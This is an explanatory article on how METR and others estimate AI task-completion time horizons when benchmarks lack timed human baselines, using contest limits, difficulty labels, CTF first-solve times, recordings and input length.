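# Inferring AI time horizons from benchmarks without timed human baselines

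## What a time horizon measures and why timed baselines are scarce

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person with the relevant skills. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It usually succeeds on shorter tasks and fails on longer ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities and potential risks of AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025.

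The time horizon addresses a weakness of benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to compare models. Models soon score close to the maximum on a benchmark and researchers replace it with a harder one, but a score of 90% on the old test can't be directly compared with 20% on the new one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated every task by how long it takes a person, so that models of very different ability fit on the same chart. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes.

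The hours in a time horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the organisation updates with new measurements. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

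### From test runs to a horizon

METR's first suite held 170 tasks. METR wrote 66 of them for the suite, and these take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, which has software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each with a fixed rating of eight hours. Among the longer tasks, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

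Kwa and colleagues had people attempt most of the tasks against the clock. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and marked every run a success or a failure, with a pass mark meant to represent human performance where a task yields a graded score. That gives, for each model, a scatter of success rates against human times. Through the scatter they fitted a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

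p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes the task, t is the human time for the task, and h is the model's time horizon, in the same unit as t. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Since σ(0) is one half, p is 50% when t equals h.

The slope, β, is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Since the logarithms are to base 2, each doubling of t lowers the expression inside σ by β. That multiplies the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) by e^β.

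If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.6, roughly the average on METR's suite, each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of failure by about 1.8. It therefore succeeds on 35% of two-hour tasks, 23% of four-hour tasks, and 14% of eight-hour tasks. An 80% success rate requires odds of failure of one to four, so β × log₂(h/t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, which puts the 80% horizon at 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With a flatter curve of β = 0.3, the same model's 80% horizon would be only about two and a half minutes.

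Slopes are directly comparable only if they use the same logarithm base. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β), which holds if the logarithms are natural. A slope of 0.6 per doubling is about 0.87 with natural logarithms. Putting 0.6 into the formula would give an 80% horizon that is a tenth of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth.

METR chooses the values of h and β that make a model's observed successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. This requires results on both short and long tasks, because results at a single length cannot determine both the curve's position and its slope. The formula also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, which is only roughly true. When Fithian (2026) relaxed this assumption in *On the estimation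 and validity of AI time horizons*, difficulty for models hardly rose between two and 30 minutes.

### How METR times people

The human times in the suite come mostly from timed baselines, in which people are timed as they attempt a task. For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. For tasks that take a few seconds, METR used its own staff and a purpose-built web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of human work. They had no baselines for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so they estimated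 those times.

A timed baseline depends on who is timed. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein explains that timing random people would give uninteresting numbers because they don't do this kind of work. METR instead looks for people who would plausibly have the task as part of their job. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, worries that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for people who can do them, yet the second is surely harder in some sense. Rein answers that METR wants to factor expertise out. Models already do well on questions that few people can answer, and task length is supposed to capture something closer to the ability to carry a piece of work through to completion.

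METR counts only successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs one hour and another four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single slow attempt affects the result less. Dropping failures is more contentious. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues think many of the failures had causes irrelevant to models: the wrong expertise, boredom, or a payment scheme that rewarded giving up early and moving to an easier task. But leaving failures out makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, where often fewer than half of attempts succeed. When Kwa and colleagues computed a time horizon for the human participants the same way they do for models, they got about an hour and a half, although METR was paying people for up to eight hours per task. They consider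 that figure artificially low because many of the failures had causes irrelevant to models.

The participants were also new to each task. On a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A two-hour horizon is therefore best read as two hours for a competent newcomer, and a benchmark whose human times come from people already familiar with the work will yield shorter horizons for the same models.

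In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calculates that METR had around three successful attempts per HCAST task, from engineers recruited primarily through its employees' professional network. He argues that nobody can generalise from so few people in one social circle to software engineers at large. His other objection, which is easier to set aside, is that METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, so people who worked slowly earned more. METR also rewarded speed by giving the fastest person on each task a bonus of the full hourly rate for the average time everyone spent on it, though this only motivates people who think they can win.

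Part of the error from small samples can be estimated. METR estimated in its 2026 note that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Under the same noise model, averaging three attempts narrows the range to a factor of about 1.8. This calculation covers random variation between people but would miss any tendency shared by the whole pool, which is Witkin's concern.

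Answering critics on METR's behalf in January 2026, Thomas Kwa concedes that tasks with baselines have few of them, that top engineers would be faster, and that different conventions for handling human times could shift horizons by more than a quarter. But he defends the trend, arguing that the suite's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length would not much change the rate at which horizons double. He also reports that adding random noise to the baselines had little effect on the results. He adds a caveat, credited to his colleague Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no baselines and a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

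This seems a fair defence of a growth rate measured over such a wide range. It is a weaker defence of the horizon estimated for any one model, and weaker still for a benchmark whose tasks all take between five minutes and an hour, because a twofold error in human time is a large part of that range.

### The price of longer tasks

Timed baselines are scarcest for long tasks, and frontier models now have time horizons in that range. The best models in 2025 typically had horizons of one or two hours. In a March 2026 note, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, more than six times the figure for o3 a year earlier, though the estimate drops to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out publicly available tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its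 current tasks.

METR has been adding longer tasks to its test suite. Its Time Horizon 1.1 release (METR, 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks with estimated human times far beyond those of the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks.

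Timing people on such tasks is expensive. Rein, speaking from memory, estimates that the HCAST baselines cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Longer tasks require more specialised people, who charge more and fail more often.

If METR wanted two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, it would need 3,200 hours of specialist work, more than all the human hours behind the original suite. At the rates Witkin reports for HCAST, $75 to $250 an hour with bonuses, this would cost $240,000 to $800,000 if every attempt succeeded. Half or more of the attempts at long tasks may fail, so a total above $1 million is quite plausible.

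### Two gaps in public benchmarks

Most developers of public benchmarks have not timed people on every task. Some supply a substitute, such as annotators' guesses or the length of a recorded demonstration, and some supply nothing. Without human times, t in the formula is unknown.

The second gap is in the data on models. METR's fit uses each model's success or failure on each task, whereas most public leaderboards give only one overall percentage per model. Many combinations of h and β could produce a score of 60%, because one number cannot determine two unknowns. Rerunning the models would fill the gap for current systems, at a cost, but not always for older ones. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 by the time Kwa and colleagues ran their tests, so they had to use the closest available substitute.

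METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a post of July 2025, is the main attempt to work around both gaps. Its purpose was to find out whether the trend in METR's software suite also holds for other kinds of work, and to do so with almost no new experiments. METR selected nine existing benchmarks that allowed at least a rough estimate of human times and had published scores for many frontier models. They cover a wide range:

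- school-competition mathematics (MATH and a mock version of AIME, an American contest)
- science questions that need an expert (GPQA Diamond)
- programming puzzles (LiveCodeBench) and repairs to open-source software (SWE-bench Verified)
- operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) and websites (WebArena)
- questions about videos (Video-MME) and the control of a robot arm (RLBench)

METR added data on Tesla's driver-assistance software, which needed a method of its own, and kept its software suite as the point of comparison.

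METR fitted the curve to the benchmarks in two ways. When it had task-level results, or separate scores for splits of a benchmark such as easy, medium and hard, it estimated h and β together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the published scores most probable. When it had only an overall percentage, it assumed that β was about 0.6, as on its own suite, and solved for the h that would reproduce the score. METR recommends the second method, which uses much less information, only when there are too few splits for the first.

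The human times are rougher too. Rein describes them as "scrappier" than those in the original suite, on which METR had spent a lot of effort. Witkin, commenting on Transformer, which published his essay, says more bluntly that many of the cross-domain horizons rest on annotators' guesses. He denies that they independently support the original trend, since the benchmarks share many of its faults. METR acknowledges the weak data in its post and urges other researchers to report results task by task. Anyone who has run a benchmark already has those results, so this part of the problem would be easy to fix.

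## Estimating human time from contest rules and difficulty ratings

Contest rules are the easiest substitute for a timed baseline to find, because organisers publish the number of problems and the time allowed. AIME, for example, gives students 180 minutes for 15 questions, or an average of 12 minutes each. But the limit applies to the whole exam, and organisers set it for a particular group of students. It doesn't show how long students spend on each question, or how long a question would take someone who ran out of time.

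The 12-minute average understates the time per correct answer, even for students who do well. Someone who works for the full three hours and gets ten answers right has spent 18 minutes per correct answer. On the hardest questions, which most students get wrong, the difference is much larger.

### METR's times for AIME

METR needed a separate time for each question, since the last questions on the paper are far harder than the first. Thomas Kwa, who took AIME four times in high school, estimated how a student should divide up the 180 minutes. He assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest and that the times are log-uniform, meaning evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. If the questions run in order from shortest to longest, each one takes longer than the one before by the same ratio, r. There are 14 steps between question 1 and question 15, so r is the fourteenth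 root of 5, or about 1.12. If question 1 takes a minutes, then

a(1 + r + r² + … + r¹⁴) = 180

The sum in brackets is 37.8. Question 1 therefore gets 4.8 minutes and question 15 gets 23.8.

METR then applied the success correction, dividing each time by the estimated probability that a student solves the question. It based these probabilities on a student who scores about ten out of 15, roughly the top 250 in the United States by its estimate. It assumed this student solves question 1 with probability 0.98 and question 15 with probability 0.10. The correction barely changes the time for question 1, which becomes 4.9 minutes, but raises the time for question 15 from 24 minutes to almost four hours.

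The middle rows of the table assume that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount from each question to the next. This gives an expected score of 9.3, reasonably close to the ten that METR had in mind.

| Question | Share of the 180 minutes | Chance of solving it | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 min | 0.98 | 4.9 min |
| 4 | 6.7 min | 0.93 | 7.2 min |
| 8 | 10.6 min | 0.70 | 15 min |
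| 12 | 16.9 min | 0.29 | 58 min |
| 15 | 23.8 min | 0.10 | 3 h 58 min |

The correction raises the ratio of the longest question time to the shortest from 5 to 49. The corrected times span 5.6 doublings, 3.3 of which come from the success rates. They add up to more than 11 hours for a three-hour paper.

The contest's rules therefore constrain these estimates less than they seem to, because the upper end of the scale depends mostly on a guess about how often one kind of student solves the hardest questions. If the longest question took ten times as long as the shortest instead of five, it would still get only 30 minutes, because the times must add up to 180 minutes. But if the student's chance of solving question 15 were 0.05 instead of 0.10, its corrected time would double to eight hours.

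This guess also affects how fast models appear to improve. METR calculates a doubling time from how long the best models took to progress from a benchmark's shortest tasks to its longest. On AIME, the same progress counts as 5.6 doublings with the correction and 2.3 without it. METR found that horizons on its mock AIME doubled about every three months. Without the correction, the doubling time would be roughly seven months.

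Some correction is needed, because a question that nine out of ten strong students get wrong is clearly not a 24-minute task for them. It is less clear whether dividing by the success rate is the right correction.

### Why divide by the success rate?

METR defines the corrected time as the total human time you would expect to spend if you kept drawing people at random from a population until one of them succeeded. Let s be the chance that a person succeeds, T₁ the average length of a successful attempt and T₀ the average length of a failed one. On average it takes 1/s people to get one success, and all but one of them fail. So

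expected total time = T₁ + (1/s − 1) × T₀

If failed and successful attempts both take time T, this simplifies to T/s. For question 15, T/s is the total time spent by ten people who work for 24 minutes each, nine of whom fail.

The assumption of equal times is doubtful in an exam, where students can skip a question or give up on it early. If the nine who fail question 15 give up after 12 minutes, the total is 2 hours 12 minutes. If they never attempt it, the total is 24 minutes. If they keep trying for more than 24 minutes each, the total is above four hours. We can't tell which total is closest to the truth from the time limit and the scores, because neither includes the time spent on wrong answers.

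The formula also describes a succession of people who each start from scratch, whereas human time is supposed to be how long one person needs. The two are equal in the special case where a person who hasn't yet solved the problem is equally likely to solve it in each further minute. Suppose such a person would need μ minutes on average with no time limit. With a cut-off after c minutes, the chance of success is s = 1 − e^(−c/μ), and the average time spent, counting both successes and failures, is μs. Dividing this average by s gives μ. For question 15, a 24-minute cut-off and a 10% success rate imply that μ is about 3 hours 46 minutes, close to METR's figure.

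Real contestants can differ from this case, so the correction can err in either direction. It overestimates the time needed by a student who is halfway through a long calculation when time runs out and may need only ten more minutes, and underestimates it for one who has never met the theorem that the question depends on and may not solve it in a week.

The correction fails when hardly anyone succeeds. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) describes an earlier study by the American research institute RAND, in which people attempted security challenges with AI assistance and almost never solved the harder ones. Dividing by a success rate close to zero would give those challenges enormous human times, which would mainly reflect who took part.

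Even when success rates are moderate, the corrected time depends heavily on the choice of population. METR chose a student who scores ten to roughly match the skill level of the people behind its other human times, and it notes that top AIME scorers would give shorter times. If a top scorer solves question 15 half the time in the same 24 minutes, the question's corrected time is 48 minutes instead of four hours. Both figures are valid, but a time horizon based on one can't be compared with one based on the other. A further complication is that METR doesn't apply the correction to its software suite.

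### Equal shares at the Mathematical Olympiad

A simpler approach is to divide the time limit by the number of problems and stop there. Researchers at OpenAI did this in July 2025, when an experimental model of theirs reached a gold-medal score on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students. The announcement by Alex Wei, one of the three researchers on the project, appears in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. He describes progress in "reasoning time horizon" across four sets of problems, with times for "top humans":

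- about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems
- about 1 minute for MATH
- about 10 minutes for AIME
- about 100 minutes for the IMO

Wei explained the arithmetic in the Scientific American interview *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). AIME allows about three hours for 15 problems, or about 12 minutes per problem. The IMO allows four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days, or 90 minutes per problem. The announcement rounds these to powers of ten, giving 10 and 100 minutes.

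Assigning every IMO problem a human time of 90 minutes is good enough for showing that models have moved from problems that take seconds to problems that take an hour or more, but it is too crude for estimating a time horizon. If all the problems have the same human time, the contest can't show how a model's success falls with length. The problems clearly differ in difficulty. OpenAI's model solved five of the six and offered no answer to the last one, and only five of the 630 human contestants got full marks.

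Applying METR's correction here would raise the estimated time for a problem that 2% of contestants solve from 90 minutes to 75 hours. This seems too long for a problem that a few teenagers solve in an afternoon, but 90 minutes is surely too short for the other 98%, who are among the best young mathematicians in their countries.

The two methods also give different times for AIME. Wei estimates ten minutes per question, while METR's corrected times average about 45 minutes if success rates on the middle questions follow the pattern in the table above. Part of the gap comes from the correction, and part comes from the reference groups, since Wei uses top humans and METR uses a strong but not exceptional contestant.

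### Turning difficulty labels into minutes

Many benchmarks have no time limit but label their problems by difficulty. These labels rank problems without giving times, so someone has to estimate how long a human would take at each difficulty level. For both MATH and LiveCodeBench, METR relied on Kwa's own experience to do this.

MATH sorts its problems into five difficulty levels. Kwa timed himself on questions from the benchmark's training set, without a calculator, until he had at least four examples at each level. He answered 24 of 28 correctly. METR modelled the times at each level as lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and divided the times by his success rate at that level.

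This estimate is the closest in this section to a timed baseline, since a person with relevant skill worked against a clock. But 28 questions over five levels is only five or six per level. If Kwa solved five out of six at some level, the correction would lengthen that level's times by 20%, and one more mistake would raise that to 50%.

More questions would reduce this kind of noise, but they wouldn't show whether Kwa is typical. He also took the next stage of the American olympiad selection three times, so he may be faster than most people with a mathematical job. If he is twice as fast, every time horizon on MATH would be half its proper value. That error would be the same for every model, so it wouldn't change the growth rate.

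METR's time estimates for LiveCodeBench are based on less evidence. Most of the benchmark's problems come from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, and AtCoder, which runs programming contests. METR used the approximate median times Kwa had taken to solve LeetCode problems while preparing for interviews: eight minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard. It then spread the problems with each label log-uniformly between half and twice the median, so easy problems range from four to 16 minutes, medium ones from ten to 40, and hard ones from 20 to 80.

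METR calls these figures a rule of thumb and says it is not particularly confident in them. They come from memory and apply times from one site to problems from another. METR also warns that newer versions of the benchmark may include more problems from Codeforces, a contest site whose problems are much harder.

An error in the ratio between hard and easy problem times would distort estimates of a model's progress more than an error that scaled all the times equally. METR's figures imply that a typical hard problem takes five times as long as an easy one, a difference of 2.3 doublings. If hard problems take 80 minutes, the ratio is ten, and a model that progresses from easy problems to hard ones has gained 3.3 doublings instead. METR's ratio may be too low, since models' success rates fall more steeply with estimated length on LiveCodeBench than on METR's suite. The steeper fall could also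 occur because hard problems are harder in ways that have little to do with length.

### First-solve times in security contests

Unlike most mathematics contests, hacking contests record when people solved each problem. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams try to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. The contest's server logs the time of each correct submission.

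Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) uses logs from four contests to rate the difficulty of 40 tasks. Each task's rating is its first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it. The ratings range from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. *Cybench* uses them to ground difficulty in real contests, not to estimate how long a typical expert would need.

Peters (2025) did treat them that way in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a hobby project by a software engineer. He ran models on five sets of tasks, from one-second terminal commands to the hardest Cybench challenges. He found that the best models of mid-2025 had a time horizon of about six minutes, and that the horizon had been doubling roughly every five months. On METR's suite, the horizon at the time was about an hour.

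Only Cybench had contest records. For his two other sets of contest challenges, Peters estimated the times with an AI model's help, using Cybench tasks as reference points. One of these sets consists of beginners' challenges that he rated at between ten seconds and ten minutes, a range that includes the six-minute horizon. Any bias in Cybench's first-solve times would therefore have affected that horizon, even though most Cybench tasks take much longer than six minutes.

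Peters suspected such a bias, writing that elite teams are probably much faster than the professionals METR hired and that this could account for a large part of the gap. A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a first-solve time is the fastest of a group, not a typical time, and Peters agreed. He also offered explanations unrelated to measurement. Breaking into a system involves long exploration with little feedback, and one wrong step can ruin an attack, whereas a programmer can usually see an error and fix it.

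#### The fastest team and the typical expert

This bias could be large. Suppose that the times teams would need for a challenge are lognormal, and that 80% of them lie within a factor of three of the typical time, the spread METR estimates for individual attempts at its own tasks. The fastest of 150 teams would then usually finish in about a ninth of the typical time, and the fastest of 4,000 in about a twentieth.

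Contests vary widely in size. Anthropic entered its model Claude in one with 161 teams, eight of which were AI systems. In the Cyber Apocalypse contest of March 2025, 3,994 teams solved at least one challenge. Under these assumptions, the first team to solve a given challenge would take more than twice as long in the smaller contest. The real effect could be larger, because teams in an open contest probably differ more in skill than the people METR hired. It could also be smaller, because not every team attempts every challenge.

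Contest regulars have other advantages over a typical professional. They recognise common types of puzzle and keep code from earlier contests ready to use. They also work in teams, so an hour of contest time may represent several hours of human work. First-solve times therefore underestimate human time.

The contest clock can also make these time estimates too long. It usually starts for all teams at once and runs whether or not they are working on a particular challenge. In the contest that Anthropic entered, the researcher responsible for Claude was moving into a new apartment and started Claude 32 minutes late. A challenge that Claude solved in its first five minutes would have been recorded as taking 37 minutes. Human times are inflated in the same way when a team leaves a challenge for later. One Cybench task, which involves tricking a program into accepting an unauthorised key, has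 a first-solve time of about seven and a half hours. The first team to solve it may have spent all of that time on the task, or most of it on other tasks.

The ratio of first-solve time to typical expert time varies, so researchers cannot correct for it with a single multiplier. The gap between the fastest team and a typical one depends on how many teams enter and how much they vary, and delays affect first-solve times most on challenges that teams put off.

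#### Other reference groups

Using more of the contest's data would help. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports on an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse and derives a time horizon of about one hour from the results. The text describes this as an hour of effort from a median participant, but the chart of the horizon is labeled "top 1% human teams". One percent of the teams that solved anything would be about 40 teams, which is still a very strong group but a much less extreme choice than the single fastest team.

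The result is ten times Peters's six minutes, for AI systems from roughly the same period. The choice of reference group can't explain the whole difference, because the AI systems were also run differently. Outside teams competed to get the best performance out of them at Cyber Apocalypse, whereas Peters, who was paying for the runs himself, gave each model one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls.

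To improve the human times, Peters (2025) then planned, in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, to pay a security expert for time estimates and reconcile them with first-solve times where those existed. *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, also by Peters, reports that this work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, whose study drew on ten professional security practitioners.

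The new study covers 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study found time horizons of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, and a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

Model progress alone can't explain the jump from six minutes to three hours. These models came out about ten months after o3, one of the best in Peters's first study. At the new study's rate of growth, a horizon would grow by a factor of 3.4 in ten months, from six minutes to about 20 minutes. Projecting back from three hours gives about 55 minutes for models from spring 2025, which is close to the estimate from Cyber Apocalypse.

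The remaining factor of nine probably comes from several changes, including better human times, different tasks and more generous limits on the models. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers raised its limit from two million to ten million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a third-party summary of the Lyptus study, gives human times of 37 minutes to 6.3 hours for the Cybench tasks, while the first-solve times ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. If the summary is right and most of the tasks are the same, the study's estimates are much longer for the easiest challenges and much shorter for the hardest. This would be expected if first-solve times are too short for easy challenges because they record the fastest team, and too long for hard ones because they run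 on the contest clock. The new estimates would also reduce the ratio of the longest time to the shortest from about 750 to 10, changing the apparent growth rate as well as the horizon.

AI is making newer contest records harder to use. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) examines first-solve times from 423 competitive releases and argues that contests are turning into competitions between AI agents and the people who configure them. If a team's agent solves a challenge, the first-solve time is not a human time, and the log may not show whether a person or an agent solved it. Records from before capable agents existed are safer to use, but they are disappearing. Peters had hoped to collect submission times from the websites of old contests but found most of them missing or inaccessible. He also wrote to the developers of the contest benchmarks he used and got no reply.

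## Estimating human time from recordings, input length and price

Most benchmarks have no contest clock, but many include another number that looks like a duration. Researchers can easily confuse how long a person works with how long a recording of the work lasts or how much material the task supplies. Suppose a task asks a question about a 40-minute cooking video. Someone skips through the video, finds the right scene and answers after three minutes, then makes a clean one-minute screen recording to show a colleague how to do it. The human time is three minutes. Using the length of the recording would underestimate it by a factor of three, and using the length of the video would overestimate it by a factor of about 13.

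The length of a recording is a good proxy for human time if the recording starts when the person first reads the task and keeps the pauses and mistakes. Input length is a good proxy if people must go through all the material at a steady pace, as when they subtitle a film. Few benchmarks fully meet either condition.

### Recordings of people using computers

OSWorld has 369 tasks on a desktop computer, such as extracting the subtitles from a video or centring a document's title. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had computer science students attempt every task, and recorded how long they took and whether they succeeded. The median time was 112 seconds, and a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. These times are closer to timed baselines than to the lengths of demonstrations, which is how METR describes them.

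The students had basic computer skills but had never used the software, so their times include some time spent learning the interface. Some of that learning time belongs in a time horizon, since METR also times newcomers, but the people METR hires already know their tools and are new only to the project. OSWorld's times are therefore probably too long by METR's usual standard.

METR applied the success correction to OSWorld by dividing every time by 0.7236, the students' overall success rate. This lengthens each task by 38%. The students' success varied a lot with task length, however, and a separate correction for each group of tasks gives different results:

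| Recorded time | Share of tasks | Students' success | METR's factor | Factor from the group's own success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 min | 29% | 84.9% | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| 1 to 3 min | 40% | 81.1% | 1.38 | 1.23 |
| Over 3 min | 30% | 49.6% | 1.38 | 2.02 |

With METR's factor, a 30-second task becomes 41 seconds and a four-minute task becomes five and a half minutes. With the separate factors, they become 35 seconds and eight minutes. The ratio between the two task lengths rises from 8 to almost 14, which adds about 0.8 of a doubling to the benchmark's range and so raises the apparent growth rate.

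Despite their faults, these times do predict which tasks are hard for models. OpenAI's GPT-4V completed 16.8% of the tasks under a minute, 13.1% of those between one and three minutes and 4.6% of the longer ones. Part of this drop may be due to the 15-step limit that Xie and colleagues set for each model, which long tasks are more likely to reach.

METR took human times for WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites, from public recordings of people doing the tasks. *WebArena* (2023) reports that five graduate students did one task from each of 170 templates, taking 110 seconds on average and succeeding 78% of the time. Most of the 812 tasks therefore have no recording of their own, and a recording of another task from the same template can be misleading. For example, "Fork metaseq" means copying one software project and is quick, but "Fork all repos from Facebook", which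 comes from the same template, requires repeating the same steps many times.

Xie and colleagues also timed people on 100 WebArena tasks, and found a median of 35 seconds and a success rate of 88%. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, since a few slow tasks can raise an average far above the median. If the times are lognormal, an average of 110 seconds and a median of 35 imply that 80% of tasks lie within a factor of seven of the median. That spread is wide but not absurd for tasks that range from looking up an order to editing a whole set of records. Even so, using 110 seconds as the typical task length would make the estimated horizon about three times too long.

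METR did not apply the success correction to WebArena, where it would have lengthened the times by 28%. It is unclear whether METR should have applied it. *WebATLAS* (2025) takes the students' 78% success rate to mean that many of the tasks cannot be done, and if so, more attempts would not help. But the students' mistakes mostly suggest carelessness. Half of their failures came from misreading the request, such as giving a travel distance instead of a travel time, or from leaving the answer or the work incomplete. They also correctly identified every task that the benchmark's designers had deliberately made impossible.

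#### What a demonstration leaves out

Recordings of successful attempts leave out the time people spent on failed ones. *VisualWebArena* (2024), which extends WebArena to tasks that involve images, reports that people often spent five to ten minutes searching for a particular post, then gave up, assuming the task was impossible. A researcher who kept only the successful recordings would lose those minutes, which are good evidence that the task is long.

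Polished demonstrations omit more of the time a task takes, because someone who knows that others will watch may work out the steps first, practise them and record only the final version. The recording then shows only how long it takes to carry out steps that were already planned.

The effect on measured progress depends on whether the missing time grows with the length of the task. Suppose people need two minutes to plan any task. A one-minute recording then represents three minutes of work and a ten-minute recording represents 12, so a tenfold difference in recording length is only a fourfold difference in human time. A model that progressed from the short task to the long one would appear to have doubled its horizon 3.3 times when it had doubled it only twice. If planning instead always takes twice as long as execution, the estimated horizon is too short by a factor of three, but the growth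 rate is correct.

#### Demonstrations without a person

RLBench is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. METR assumed that human times equal the lengths of the recorded demonstrations for the 18 tasks that researchers usually use for evaluation. *RVT* (2023) lists these tasks, which include opening a drawer, screwing in a light bulb and stacking cups. According to *RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019), motion-planning software, not a person, produces the demonstrations by moving the arm through a series of points that the task's designer chose beforehand, so their lengths leave out most of the thinking.

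The demonstrations in their sample of 75 tasks last 100 to 1,000 simulator steps, which would be 5 to 50 seconds at 20 steps per second. These times depend on how fast the software moves the arm, and it is unclear which human time they should match. A person opens a drawer by hand in about a second, but might need a minute with a remote-controlled arm. Demonstration length can probably be used to rank the tasks, since longer demonstrations usually involve more actions. But of the three benchmarks, this one has the weakest basis for estimating human time.

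### The length of the input

Models can now quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. *Where's my ten minute AGI* contrasts this with OSWorld, where the best systems then available completed a little over 40% of tasks that take people about two minutes. If reading time counted as human time, the same models would have a horizon of days for searching long texts and under two minutes on OSWorld.

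Video benchmarks allow a more careful test, because they contain similar questions about recordings of very different lengths. *Video-MME* (2024) has 2,700 four-choice questions about videos, including a short group (under two minutes, averaging 81 seconds) and a long group (30 to 60 minutes, averaging 41 minutes). Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on the short group and 67.4% on the long one. The average length doubles almost five times between the two groups, and each doubling multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.17, compared with about 1.8 on METR's software suite.

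The curve is so flat that the horizon is almost arbitrary. METR extrapolates that accuracy would fall below 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. But random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right, so a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 62.5%. With that threshold, the same scores give a horizon of about two hours. METR left Video-MME out of its main analysis because the slope was too weak.

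Even this small loss may not be due to length. *Video-MME* gives two other reasons: the long videos have a larger share of reasoning questions, and models usually see fewer frames per minute of them. Gemini got one frame per second for short videos and one every two seconds for long ones. When it also had the subtitles, its score fell only from 84.5% on short videos to 77.4% on long ones, and the slope was about 40% lower than without them.

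#### Counting only the relevant footage

An hour-long video might be no harder than a short one if most of it is irrelevant to the question, and the length of the relevant parts would then be a better measure of difficulty. The choice makes little difference on Video-MME, because the relevant footage grows about as fast as the videos do. Annotators found that the median question needs 26 seconds of footage in the short-video group and almost 15 minutes in the long-video group.

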